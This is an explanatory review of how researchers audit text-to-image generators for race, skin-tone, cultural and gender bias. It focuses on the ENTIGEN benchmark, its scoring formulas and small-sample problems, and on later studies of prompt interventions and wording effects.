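# Measuring bias in text-to-image models beyond gender: race, skin tone and culture across professions, objects and cultural scenes

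## What an audit of an image generator counts

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Examples include DALL-E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen. Most prompts leave out many details that a picture has to show. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" does not specify the doctor's gender, race, age or surroundings, so the model fills them in from patterns in the images and captions it was trained on. Researchers audit generators by systematically testing how they fill in such details. They check, for example, whether doctors are nearly always White, which skin tones appear in which jobs, and whose customs are shown when the prompt is only "a wedding". They mostly use neutral prompts, which name no gender, race, skin tone or culture.

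The same prompt gives a different picture on each run, because the model starts from random noise and turns it step by step into an image that fits the words. One picture therefore can't show whether the model is biased. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) opens with an imagined third grader who asks her school's AI tool for "a lawyer", gets a white man, tries again, and by the sixth picture has concluded that lawyers don't look like her. Six pictures may be enough to do harm, but they are weak evidence about the generator. About 63% of US physicians are White, so a generator that matched the medical profession exactly would still produce six White doctors in a row about one time in sixteen. Bias here is a property of the shares in which different kinds of people appear over many runs, and an auditor has to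 estimate those shares from a sample.

The distribution also differs from model to model. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* found women in 78% of DALL-E 3's images of adult critical-care physicians, 20% of Stable Diffusion 3.0's and 9% of Midjourney 6.0's. Women made up 27% of US attending physicians in that field. A general claim that AI draws doctors as men would be wrong about DALL-E 3 and would understate the skew in Midjourney.

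### One hundred doctors

To audit how an image generator depicts doctors, an auditor might run the prompt "a doctor" 100 times, put each depicted doctor into a group, calculate each group's share, and compare the shares with some standard. *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* (Lee, Morcos and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger audit of this kind. The researchers gave five generators four wordings, such as "photo of a doctor in the United States", and collected 50 images per wording from each generator, 1,000 in all. They discarded and replaced any image that showed several faces or only part of one.

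The next step, group assignment, puts each image into one group on a social axis, a dimension such as gender, race, skin tone or culture along which auditors sort depicted people or scenes. Lee and colleagues had two raters sort every image and settle disagreements by consensus. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, used the majority label from three paid online workers and dropped any image on which all three differed. Dropping an unassigned image, one that nobody can place in a group, changes the other groups' shares. Larger audits use a classifier, a program that outputs a group label for an image. Lately the classifier is often a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. Mucher and colleagues, for instance, sent every image to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and instructed it to reply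 with exactly one of five racial categories.

Raters and classifiers record a perceived attribute, which is what a viewer or a machine takes the depicted person to be. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Stable Bias* that fictional people have no inherent gender or ethnicity, so a generated doctor, unlike a real one, has no self-reported race to check a label against. Auditors instead check whether different viewers give the same answer.

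The usual measure of this is kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers. The correction matters most when one group dominates. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of clips from OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, coders agreed about apparent age 89% of the time, but they had put 88% of the figures between 20 and 30. The formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement, and kappa was only 0.38. Lee and colleagues reported high kappas of 0.81 for race and 0.88 for gender. Even a high kappa only means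 that the raters were consistent, and they may be consistent because they share a stereotype.

Scaled down to 100 images, the totals in Lee and colleagues' audit are 82 White doctors, 12 Black, 4 Asian, 1 Latino and 1 whom the raters put in none of these groups. With 100 independent images, the 95% margin of error on the White share is roughly 7 or 8 percentage points, so a true share of 63% is very unlikely. With 12 images, the margin would be about 22 points, and the audit could not distinguish 82% from 63%. Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Medicine*, generated 100 images for each of 19 medical specialties and found significant gender gaps in most of them. They attribute an earlier study's finding of no significant differences partly to its sample of only 12 faces per specialty. None of these margins accounts for mistakes in assigning people to groups, which generating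 more images would not correct.

In the last step, the auditor compares the group shares in the output with a chosen set of shares, called the reference distribution. Lee and colleagues used a 2023 survey of US physicians. White doctors made up 82% of the images and 63% of the profession, Asian doctors 4% and 21%, and Latino doctors 1% and 7%. Black doctors were overrepresented, at 12% of the images and 6% of the profession, and half of the images of them came from one of the five generators. Counting only White and non-White faces would have missed this overrepresentation. If the reference had been equal shares for the four named groups, 12% would have been far too low rather than double the reference share.

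The measurement is the same either way, and only the norm has changed. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) propose keeping "bias" for the measured skew and "fairness" for the ideal an auditor defends, and complain that the literature often mixes them up. Many audits would be clearer if they made this distinction.

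### Race, skin tone and culture

Race is a social category that people assign using physical features such as skin colour, hair and facial shape. The categories and their boundaries depend on the place and its history. Naik and Nushi distinguish race from ethnicity, which concerns a person's background of traditions, language and history. Skin tone is a visible continuum from light to dark that a computer can measure from pixels, though lighting and shadow interfere with the measurement. The parts of culture that a picture can show are customs, dress, food, buildings and places.

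In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, the first extensive review of this literature, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for often treating skin tone as race and nationality as culture. They even write that race and ethnicity "can never be inferred from images". Taken strictly, that would rule out the racial half of Lee and colleagues' audit. It is more workable to read Lee and colleagues' 82% as the share of generated doctors whom two raters perceived as White. That figure is still useful because other viewers will also perceive the doctors as belonging to some race.

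Mucher and colleagues' results show that race and skin tone cannot substitute for each other in an audit. They measured lightness on the L* scale, which runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and belongs to CIELAB, a colour system in which distances approximate the differences people perceive. Among images that their classifier labelled Black, average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. An audit of race alone would miss these differences. Skin tone alone is also insufficient, because Hispanic people can have any skin tone. "Hispanic" was also the category on which the human raters and the classifier disagreed most, usually over whether the person was Hispanic or White.

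Comparing a figure for skin tone with one for race can mislead, even when both are correct. Wan and colleagues repeat two figures about prisoners. Stable Diffusion gave dark skin to over 80% of the "inmates" it drew, while people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. There may well be a large bias, but the first figure counts skin tones and the second counts races, so the difference between them does not give its size.

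Culture is distinct from both race and skin tone. A photograph of a laid wedding table can reflect a culture without showing any people. A generator could also vary the skin tone of the brides it draws but put them all in white dresses outside a church, and it would still pass an audit of skin tone. Countries are an imprecise stand-in for cultures, though they are easy to name in prompts. Wan and colleagues note that many countries have many cultures. A prompt for "a wedding in India" doesn't specify which of them to show.

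### The harms behind the counts

Wan and colleagues sort the field into gender bias, skin-tone bias and geo-cultural bias. Across these axes auditors look for three sorts of harm.

Among other things, an audit counts how often a group is missing from the images altogether. In Naik and Nushi's audit, DALL-E 2 produced no Black people for 72% of the occupations they tried, and Stable Diffusion v1 produced none for 37%. Both models are long out of date, but the test is the same today. For culture, absence means that when a prompt names no country, the weddings or festivals in the images resemble those of only a few countries. Images of events from such prompts were closest to those for the United States, Germany and Australia, and furthest from those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea.

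Another kind of bias is stereotyping, where a group does appear but in a fixed role or manner. Wan and colleagues cite models that drew "attractive" people as white and "poor" people as people of colour, and that filled pictures of Africa with signs of poverty. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), report a less obvious kind, in which Stable Diffusion XL made people of the same race look alike. Counting each group's share of the images cannot detect this, because a generator could match the census exactly and still give every Black doctor the same face.

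The third is worse image quality for some groups. Naik and Nushi compared generated pictures with photographs from the web and found that, with a few exceptions, the pictures were more lifelike when the prompt named the gender that dominated the job. Pictures of female nurses, for example, were more lifelike than pictures of male nurses. Smith and colleagues suspect something similar for skin tone and culture, because many generators compress images internally and may lose fine detail that was rare in the training data, such as certain skin tones or cultural objects. This effect still needs to be measured.

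How much a demographic skew matters depends on what the picture is for. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* reports that 69% of generated ophthalmologists were men, compared with 73% in the US profession. The difference is a small error if the pictures are meant to reflect the profession, though someone who wants equal numbers of men and women would consider it a small improvement.

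*Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness in computing, proposes short forms called THUMB cards, meant to fit an audit to the generator's intended use. On each card the auditor records where people will use the generator, how bias would show up in the pictures there, an example, which harms might plausibly follow, and which measurements would test for them. The paper lists five harms: skewed representation, stereotyping, degrading depiction, poorer service for some groups, and effects on real decisions or beliefs about who belongs in a role. Its three sample cards use the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act. For police sketches from a witness's description, a high-risk use, the card calls for several kinds of measurement and for checks that the result holds across repeated runs and rewordings. For classroom illustrations, counting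 who appears over a relevant set of prompts may be enough. The same skew towards men could appear in both settings, and the auditor has to explain on the cards why it deserves more work in one of them.

The cards cover only gender, and Luna and colleagues have not yet tested them with working auditors. They call covering other attributes a natural next step, but this looks difficult because most of the measurements in their catalogue begin by predicting a gender for each image, and labels for other attributes are less reliable.

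### Why gender came first

Wan and colleagues reviewed 36 papers in 2024, of which 32 studied gender and only 6 studied geo-cultural bias. Their main table lists 15 under skin tone. Smith and colleagues found in a survey two years later that automated audits combining more than one axis were still usually limited to gender and race.

Part of the explanation is that gender has an obvious place in law and policy. Gender is also easier to label. *Imagining an Engineer* reported this in 2018 for an older type of image generator, and Garcia, Hirota and colleagues found the same with real photographs in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023). In *A Friendly Face* (2023), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi labelled the output of three text-to-image models themselves. They suggested that gender was easier because nearly all the people depicted looked clearly male or female, whereas skin colour varied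 along a spectrum and changed with the lighting. The gap is smaller in some later audits, including *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), in which four annotators labelled images from DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4.

| Study | Kappa, gender | Kappa, race or skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| *Imagining an Engineer* | 0.77 | 0.33 (skin colour) |
| Garcia and colleagues | "almost perfect" | 0.24 (six skin types); 0.59 (lighter or darker) |
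| Fraser and colleagues | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.64 (skin colour) |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.81 (race) |
| *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* | 0.82 | 0.74 (race) |
| *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* | 1.00 | 0.53 (race) |

These figures come from different images and different sets of categories, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Agreement also depends heavily on the images. In *Beyond the stereotypes*, an audit of generated images of anaesthesiologists, agreement on race ranged from 0.13 for one combination of prompt and generator to 0.87 for another. Automated labelling has had the same problem as human labelling. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues checked a vision-language model against 750 hand-labelled images and found it was right 99.9% of the time on gender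 and 63.4% on skin tone.

When labels are this uncertain, auditors tend to leave the attribute out of their analysis. The Sora 2 study dropped race. Sutera and colleagues ran statistical tests on gender but not on race, having marked 46% of their psychiatrists "other or unknown". Meanwhile, *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark its developers ran on eight image generators, found that recent models showed less gender bias but that racial bias persisted.

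## An early audit on three axes: professions, objects and weddings

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to cover gender, skin colour and culture in a single audit. Their paper, *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022), introduced a benchmark called ENTIGEN and ran it on the image generators minDALL-E, DALL-E mini and Stable Diffusion 1.4. These models are now outdated, so their scores can't be used to judge current ones. The method is still worth examining because it is small enough to check by hand and researchers were still using its prompts as a baseline in 2026.

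### The prompts and the labels

ENTIGEN starts from 36 neutral prompts. Twenty-five name a profession ("a photo of a doctor"), eight name something a person wears, such as a suit, a scarf or makeup, and three ask for a bride, a groom or a wedding. The profession and object prompts are used to measure gender and skin colour, and the wedding prompts to measure culture. Each of these attributes has only two groups: man and woman, light-skinned and dark-skinned, or Western and non-Western.

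The researchers then wrote longer versions of each prompt. Some add what they call an ethical intervention, a phrase meant to encourage variety without describing anyone's appearance. For a doctor, one such phrase is "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender", and for weddings the phrases are "from diverse cultures" and "from different cultures". Other versions add an irrelevant moral, such as "if honesty is the best policy". These serve as placebos, since a remark about honesty shouldn't change who appears in the picture. The total of 246 prompts is consistent with seven versions of every profession and object prompt and five of every wedding prompt. Each generator produced nine images per prompt.

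ENTIGEN therefore both audits generators and tests a remedy. It uses neutral prompts to measure what a generator draws by default, and longer ones to measure whether a few extra words can change it.

Three workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged each image in the hand-labelled part of the study. They first said whether it showed a recognisable person and matched the prompt. If it showed a person, they chose a gender and a skin colour or answered "Can't judge", and the majority answer became the label. Bansal and colleagues gave the workers no skin-tone scale, so the workers used their own perception to separate light skin from dark.

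For the rest of the images, the researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They discarded any image that matched "a photo of an object" better than "a photo of a person". They labeled each remaining image with the best match among three descriptions: a person who looks like a man, a person who looks like a woman, and a person with an uncertain gender.

### How difficulty and money shaped the coverage

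CLIP agreed with the human labels on 78–85% of images for gender and 67–78% for skin colour, and the researchers used it only for gender. Even the gender figures are less reassuring than they look, because they are raw agreement rates, which, unlike kappa, don't correct for chance.

The team had no usable classifier for skin colour, so it relied entirely on paid human labels, which it says a limited budget restricted to a few prompts. People judged images for two of the 25 professions (doctor and police officer), three of the eight objects (suit, scarf and makeup) and all three wedding prompts. As a result, only five of the 33 professions and objects have skin colour results, though all 33 have gender results. People labelled images for every culture prompt only because there were so few.

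Bansal and colleagues paid $10 an hour for labelling and spent about $60, enough for six hours of work. The hand-labelled results they report cover roughly 1,100 images and 3,300 judgements, which works out to about six and a half seconds per judgement. All 246 prompts would have produced six times as many images, so labelling everything by hand at the same pace would have cost around $360.

### The two scores

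To summarise a category such as professions, the researchers compute a diversity score. For each profession k, let a_k be the number of images in one group (say, men) and b_k the number in the other (women). Then

diversity = Σ |a_k − b_k| / Σ (a_k + b_k)

where both sums run over all the professions. Despite the name, a low score means more diversity. It is 0 when every profession splits evenly and 1 when every profession shows only one group. For a single profession, a score of D means that the larger group has a share of (1 + D)/2, so 0.8 corresponds to a 90:10 split.

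The absolute value removes the direction of the skew. To recover it, the researchers also compute a signed bias score for each profession or object:

bias_k = (a_k − b_k) / (a_k + b_k)

This score runs from +1, when everyone is in the first group, to −1, when everyone is in the second. Suppose a generator draws eight men and one woman as police officers, and one man and eight women wearing makeup. The bias scores are +0.78 and −0.78. Their average is zero, which would hide two strong stereotypes, but the diversity score over both prompts is 0.78. An auditor needs the diversity score so that opposite skews don't cancel, and the signed scores to see which group dominates in each prompt.

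Both formulas exclude unassigned images. If nine images contain six apparent men, one apparent woman and two people whose gender the workers could not judge, the bias score is (6 − 1)/7, or 0.71. If the workers had assigned those two, the score could have ranged from 0.33 (both women) to 0.78 (both men).

### What the human judges found

The table gives diversity scores from the human labels. The first row for each axis is the neutral prompt.

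| Axis and prompts | Words added | minDALL-E | DALL-E mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, two professions | none | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Gender, two professions | "irrespective of their gender" | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Gender, two professions | honesty placebo | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Gender, two professions | compassion placebo | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Skin colour, two professions | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
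| Skin colour, two professions | "irrespective of their skin color" | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Skin colour, two professions | honesty placebo | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Skin colour, two professions | compassion placebo | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Culture, three wedding prompts | none | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Culture, three wedding prompts | "from diverse cultures" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Culture, three wedding prompts | "from different cultures" | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
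| Culture, three wedding prompts | honesty placebo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Culture, three wedding prompts | compassion placebo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The neutral prompts produced very uniform images. All three generators scored 1 on skin colour, which means that for each generator, every doctor the workers could label fell into the same group, and so did every police officer. The wedding scores were nearly as extreme, and the sample images of brides from the neutral prompt all show Western weddings.

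The interventions appear to help. With "from diverse cultures", Stable Diffusion's culture score fell from 0.92 to 0.33, the largest drop in the table. If all three wedding prompts skewed in the same direction, the larger group's share fell from about 96% to about 67%. The placebos barely changed Stable Diffusion's culture score and raised the other two generators' scores to 1, so the added words about culture probably caused the drop. This is an easy test, though, because "a bride from diverse cultures" comes close to specifying the result, while "irrespective of their skin color" only states a principle.

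The evidence is much weaker for people's gender and skin colour, because the placebos often did as well as the actual interventions. The compassion placebo lowered DALL-E mini's gender score slightly more than the gender intervention did. The honesty placebo lowered minDALL-E's skin-colour score to 0.60, whereas the skin-colour intervention lowered it only to 0.71. The honesty placebo also appeared to make Stable Diffusion's professions much more balanced by gender, lowering the score from 0.82 to 0.53. Yet when CLIP labelled all 25 professions, the same placebo raised Stable Diffusion's gender score from 0.84 to 0.93. A remark about honesty is unlikely to affect gender at all, let alone in opposite directions, so the likelier explanation is noise in a sample of two professions.

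Bansal and colleagues write that the results for objects support similar conclusions, but the skin-colour scores don't clearly support them. The skin-colour intervention made DALL-E mini more diverse, moving its score from 1 to 0.52. The other two models became less diverse, with minDALL-E going from 0.69 to 1 and Stable Diffusion from 0.65 to 0.67.

Stable Diffusion's first two gender scores in the table may also be a copying error. No split of 18 or fewer images can give 0.68 under the published formula. The same pair of numbers, 0.82 and 0.68, appears in the study's results for objects, where there were up to 27 images and 13/19 gives 0.68. Because the audit is small, this one error would affect the main comparison for one of the three generators.

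### The small-sample floor

A perfectly balanced generator would not score 0 on this scale. Suppose it draws men and women with equal probability, and an auditor collects nine images of doctors. Nine is odd, so the best possible result is a 5–4 split. The chances work out like this:

| Split of nine images | Absolute difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 1 | 49.2% |
| 6–3 | 3 | 32.8% |
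| 7–2 | 5 | 14.1% |
| 8–1 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 9–0 | 9 | 0.4% |

The average absolute difference is 2.46. Dividing by nine gives 0.27, the average diversity score for a generator with no skew at ENTIGEN's sample size.

Adding more professions does not lower this floor. A balanced generator would still average 0.27 over 25 professions with nine images each, though with less variation. More images per profession do lower it, to about 0.8/√n for n images, so 100 images would bring it down to 0.08. The distortion also shrinks as the true skew grows. A generator with a 70:30 split has a true score of 0.40 and averages about 0.44 on nine images, and at 90:10 the difference is negligible. Small samples therefore don't explain the neutral wedding scores of around 0.9. Stable Diffusion's 0.33 with "from diverse cultures" is not clearly above the floor, since a perfectly even generator would score at least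 that high over three prompts about two times in five. The prompt may therefore have removed the measured skew altogether.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved more generally that common summary measures of how much a system's accuracy varies between groups overstate that variation on average. As with the coin flips, chance raises or lowers a difference equally often, but once an auditor takes absolute values, a departure from zero in either direction counts as disparity. The overstatement is worst when some groups have few members. To correct it, they use squared deviations, for which the expected contribution of chance is known, and subtract that contribution.

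The same idea works for the signed bias score. With n labelled images, (n × bias² − 1)/(n − 1) estimates the square of the true bias and averages zero for a balanced generator. A 6–3 split has a bias of 0.33 and a corrected value of exactly 0, while a 9–0 split still gives 1. Individual values can be negative, which is necessary for the average to be right.

Dropping images raises the floor, and in ENTIGEN some prompts lost more images than others. With the neutral profession prompts, Stable Diffusion produced an average of 8.5 images per profession that workers judged recognisable and true to the prompt. With the skin-colour intervention, it produced 3.5. If only those images received labels, the floor rose from 0.27 to about 0.43. Bansal and colleagues divide by the number of labelled images to compare prompts that lost different numbers of images, but this does not remove the difference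 in floors. The higher floor makes an intervention that produces many unusable images look less successful than it was. Stable Diffusion's skin-colour score of 0.50 with the intervention is close to what a balanced generator would get from so few images.

High scores from tiny samples are uncertain too. minDALL-E averaged four usable images per profession from the neutral prompt, so its skin-colour score of 1 is based on about eight people. If one in ten of its doctors and police officers had belonged to the other group, a sample of eight would have included none of them 43% of the time.

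ENTIGEN reports no margin of error for its scores. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a later paper on generators, treats the measured share as the result of repeated independent draws and puts a Clopper-Pearson interval around it, a conservative method that works for small samples. For nine light-skinned doctors out of nine, this method gives a 95% interval for the true share of 66% to 100%, corresponding to bias scores from 0.33 to 1.

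### Crowds, weddings and the people judging them

Many of Stable Diffusion's images were left out of the score because they showed several people, which often happened when the prompt included an intervention. The workers could not give a group one gender or one skin colour. Yet a picture of several different doctors is a reasonable response to a prompt saying that anyone can be a doctor, and a model that produced a mixed group for every intervention would contribute nothing to its own diversity score. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the score alone gives no reliable estimate for Stable Diffusion. Auditors could count people instead of pictures, but they would then have to account for the fact that people in the same picture are not independent draws.

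The culture axis has a different weakness, because it groups weddings in Lagos, Jaipur and Seoul together as "non-Western". A generator that drew half its weddings as Western and half as Indian would score a perfect 0, with every other culture missing. Something like this may have happened. When the researchers added "culture" to the prompt, Indian and Chinese pictures appeared. They attribute this to the training captions, where they found "culture" alongside "Indian" 394 times, "Chinese" 322 times and "Western" 75 times. If they're right, the added word steered the models towards two well-captioned traditions, and this was scored as diversity in general. Later studies measure culture by country or by what the picture contains.

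An equal split is also a strange ideal for this axis. Most of the world's weddings take place outside the West, so a generator that matched that proportion would get a poor diversity score. Only the signed score would show that its skew was toward non-Western weddings.

All of these labels came from annotators in the United States and the United Kingdom, which the researchers list as a limitation. This probably matters most for the culture labels. A couple in a white dress and a dark suit could be marrying in Texas or in Seoul, and a British or American worker may well call both weddings Western. Majority voting among three such workers corrects individual mistakes but not the assumptions they share. The labels for light and dark skin have the same problem, since the workers had to decide for themselves where the boundary lies.

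### Later tests of the interventions

Bansal and colleagues did not recommend their interventions as a practical way to reduce bias, but they did find signs that particular phrases mattered. With "irrespective of their gender" in the prompt, DALL-E mini drew men in makeup. When they removed the phrase from two prompts, the model went back to drawing mostly men as police officers and mostly women in makeup. The full phrase appeared only once in the training captions they searched, so they could not explain how the model had learned to respond to it.

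A year later Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*, tested the skin-colour intervention on the newer generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney 5 and Stable Diffusion XL. They added prompts for which the stereotype is dark skin, which ENTIGEN's hand-labelled professions lacked. They paired a lawyer with a felon, a wealthy person with a low-income person, and a person in a suit with one in a basketball jersey. They generated 12 images for each wording and rated skin colour themselves as lighter, medium or darker.

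The neutral prompts gave the expected pattern, with mostly light-skinned lawyers and mostly dark-skinned felons. The intervention made the lawyers darker, which agrees with ENTIGEN, but in Midjourney and Stable Diffusion it made all of them dark-skinned, so the results were still uniform. It also pushed the felons further towards dark skin, strengthening the stereotype it was supposed to weaken. Fraser and colleagues got similar results when they added only the words "skin color" to the prompts, so the models were evidently reacting to the keywords and not to the principle.

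Their explanation is that people write captions about what seems unusual. A caption for a photograph of a white lawyer rarely mentions skin, so the phrase "skin color" becomes associated with darker skin. When they searched for the phrase in LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images used to train many generators, most of the results showed darker-skinned people. The study is a small pilot, and the researchers chose prompts they already knew gave biased results. Still, it makes ENTIGEN's improvements harder to interpret. If the images change from showing only light-skinned people to only dark-skinned people, the diversity score stays at 1. A partial overshoot counts as progress until dark skin dominates as heavily as light skin did before.

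Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, repeated the comparison on 30 occupations with Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for photographic portraits. They measured skin tone automatically, sorted it into light, medium and dark bands, and calculated an error by adding up the squared differences between each band's share and one third. The error is 0 when the bands are equal and 0.67 when everyone falls into one band. It was 0.129 without any intervention and 0.378 with ENTIGEN's method, which produced dark skin tones in 78% of the images for high-status jobs and 93% for low-status ones. Nizam and Davis were promoting a rival method, which reached 0.030 by generating set numbers of images for each group, so they had a reason to choose a test that suited it. But ENTIGEN's method failed in the same direction as in the 2023 pilot, which covered fewer jobs and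 measured skin tone differently.

Over-correction has also happened in a commercial product. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) recounts that Google suspended image generation in Gemini in February 2024 after the system, designed to promote diversity, drew racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings. Those pictures would have scored well on ENTIGEN's diversity measure, under which an even split is ideal whatever the prompt.

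The default that ENTIGEN measured still appears in models newer than the three it tested. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, asked four models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. All four produced a white couple. One illustrative prompt can't show how often this happens, and the example concerns race more than wedding customs.

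In the same study, however, rewording prompts reduced stereotyping when the rewriter was told which stereotype to counter. The researchers had a language model rewrite prompts for Qwen-Image, a recent generator, and scored the images out of 100 for matching the original prompt while avoiding the stereotype. Rewriting without further guidance didn't help, with the score going from 27.4 to 26.6. When the model was told which stereotype to counter, it produced wording much like ENTIGEN's, such as "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender", and the score rose to 36.0. A second automated judge also found less stereotyping in these images but no significant gain in the combined score.

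## Choosing prompts and a standard of comparison

ENTIGEN used 36 prompts and treated an even split as the ideal for all of them. Other auditors use different standards, but their prompts limit which ones they can use. They can compare images generated from "a photo of a doctor" with figures on who practises medicine, but they will find no official figures for people wearing scarves. Nobody has settled whether the right mix for "a wedding" should match each country's share of weddings, match its share of the generator's users, or give every tradition an equal share, so auditors would have to decide that first.

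### Beyond professions

Most bias audits prompt models for images of people at work. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) also covers everyday activities, places and objects. Its 3,217 prompts, such as "a person and a pillow", do not specify gender. The researchers generated 200 images per prompt with each of five open models (two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5).

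A detector located the people in each image, and a vision-language model labelled each person's gender from a cropped picture, so that the background would not affect the label. The researchers dropped images with no person, with nobody whose gender was clear, or with both men and women. If fewer than 100 of a prompt's 200 images remained for a model, they dropped the prompt for that model. They kept 2,293,295 of the 3,217,000 images.

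| Prompt family | Prompts | Images kept | Highest share of women | Lowest share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 1,405 | 62% | baby care, 88% | football, 2% |
| Places | 737 | 76% | schools, 68% | car-related places, 7% |
| Objects | 500 | 64% | underwear and swimwear, 83% | metal objects, 21% |
| Occupations | 575 | 94% | nursing, 96% | installers, about 0% |

The last two columns show groups of similar prompts, averaged over the five models. Occupation prompts were the most skewed, and most of them produced almost only men. Object prompts were much more balanced, and most produced around 40% women. An audit of professions alone therefore exaggerates how skewed a generator is in general. Profession images are also the easiest to count. More than a third of the activity and object images were excluded from the analysis, and because images showing both a man and a woman counted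 as unusable, the remaining images may not be typical.

Girrbach and colleagues could test whether the generators exaggerate real gender imbalances only for occupations, where US labour statistics gave the share of women in 365 of the 575 jobs. Depending on the model, the generators increased the majority's share in 79% to 88% of the jobs held mostly by men and in 41% to 63% of those held mostly by women. The researchers suspect similar exaggeration in the other prompt families but can't demonstrate it. For household chores, they had to rely on research into who usually does them, including a study from 1989.

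The audit covers only gender. The US table it uses also breaks jobs down by race and Hispanic ethnicity, so an auditor with good enough labels could extend the comparison to race.

### Objects in both directions

Girrbach and colleagues named an object in the prompt and counted who appeared with it. In *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection*, Mannering (2023) instead named a person and used a program to detect and count the objects that appeared. The prompts came in pairs, such as "a man holding an item" and "a woman holding an item", with the same starting noise for both. Fifty templates, four words (man, woman, boy, girl) and five images per prompt gave 1,000 images from each of two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E mini.

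The two designs can give different results. In Girrbach and colleagues' audit, women appeared in only 27% of images with musical instruments. Flutes and violins had the highest shares of women among the instruments, as human stereotypes would predict. Results from neutral prompts reflect both the model's gender associations with the object and its general tendency to draw men. Mannering's prompts remove the effect of that tendency because half specify a man or boy and half a woman or girl.

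Stable Diffusion produced 38 ties from male prompts and 5 from female prompts. Handbags showed the opposite pattern, with 7 from male prompts and 25 from female prompts, and all 9 bicycles came from male prompts. The smaller differences are weak evidence. Mannering asks whether the counts for bowls (3 male, 9 female), cups (2 male, 7 female) and bottles (1 male, 5 female) mean that the model puts women in domestic settings. But if male and female prompts were equally likely to produce a bowl, a gap at least this wide would still occur about one time in seven, and the audit compared about 60 kinds of object.

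Mannering also measures bias by the p-value of a chi-squared test, which was 0.000009 for Stable Diffusion and 0.042 for DALL-E mini, and suggests that DALL-E mini may be less biased. But a p-value depends on the number of objects as well as the size of the gap, and Mannering acknowledges that the detector found far fewer objects in DALL-E mini's blurrier pictures. For neckties, the gap was about as wide in both models.

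Both generators are long out of date, but the design would work well for measuring racial bias. An auditor who names the race in the prompt doesn't have to guess it from the picture and only has to label the objects. Mannering proposed this extension but did not try it.

### Four ways to ask for a person

Even a prompt that mentions only a person involves a choice of words. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested four wordings on two commercial generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. Each prompt ended with "photorealistic" and was used to generate 400 images per model. The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier labelled as men.

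| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

With 400 images the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain GPT Image's results. An auditor who wrote "someone" would conclude that the model favours women, while one who wrote "a human being" would find almost no women. The average over the four wordings is 70.6% men, but that figure depends as much on Balestri's choice of prompts as on the model.

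The classifier labelled about 96% of the people in Gemini's images and 97% of those in GPT Image's as white, with little change between wordings. It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black. Balestri also measured skin tone from the pixels, and Gemini's results on that measure did shift with the wording. Testing how wording affects one axis therefore doesn't show how it affects another.

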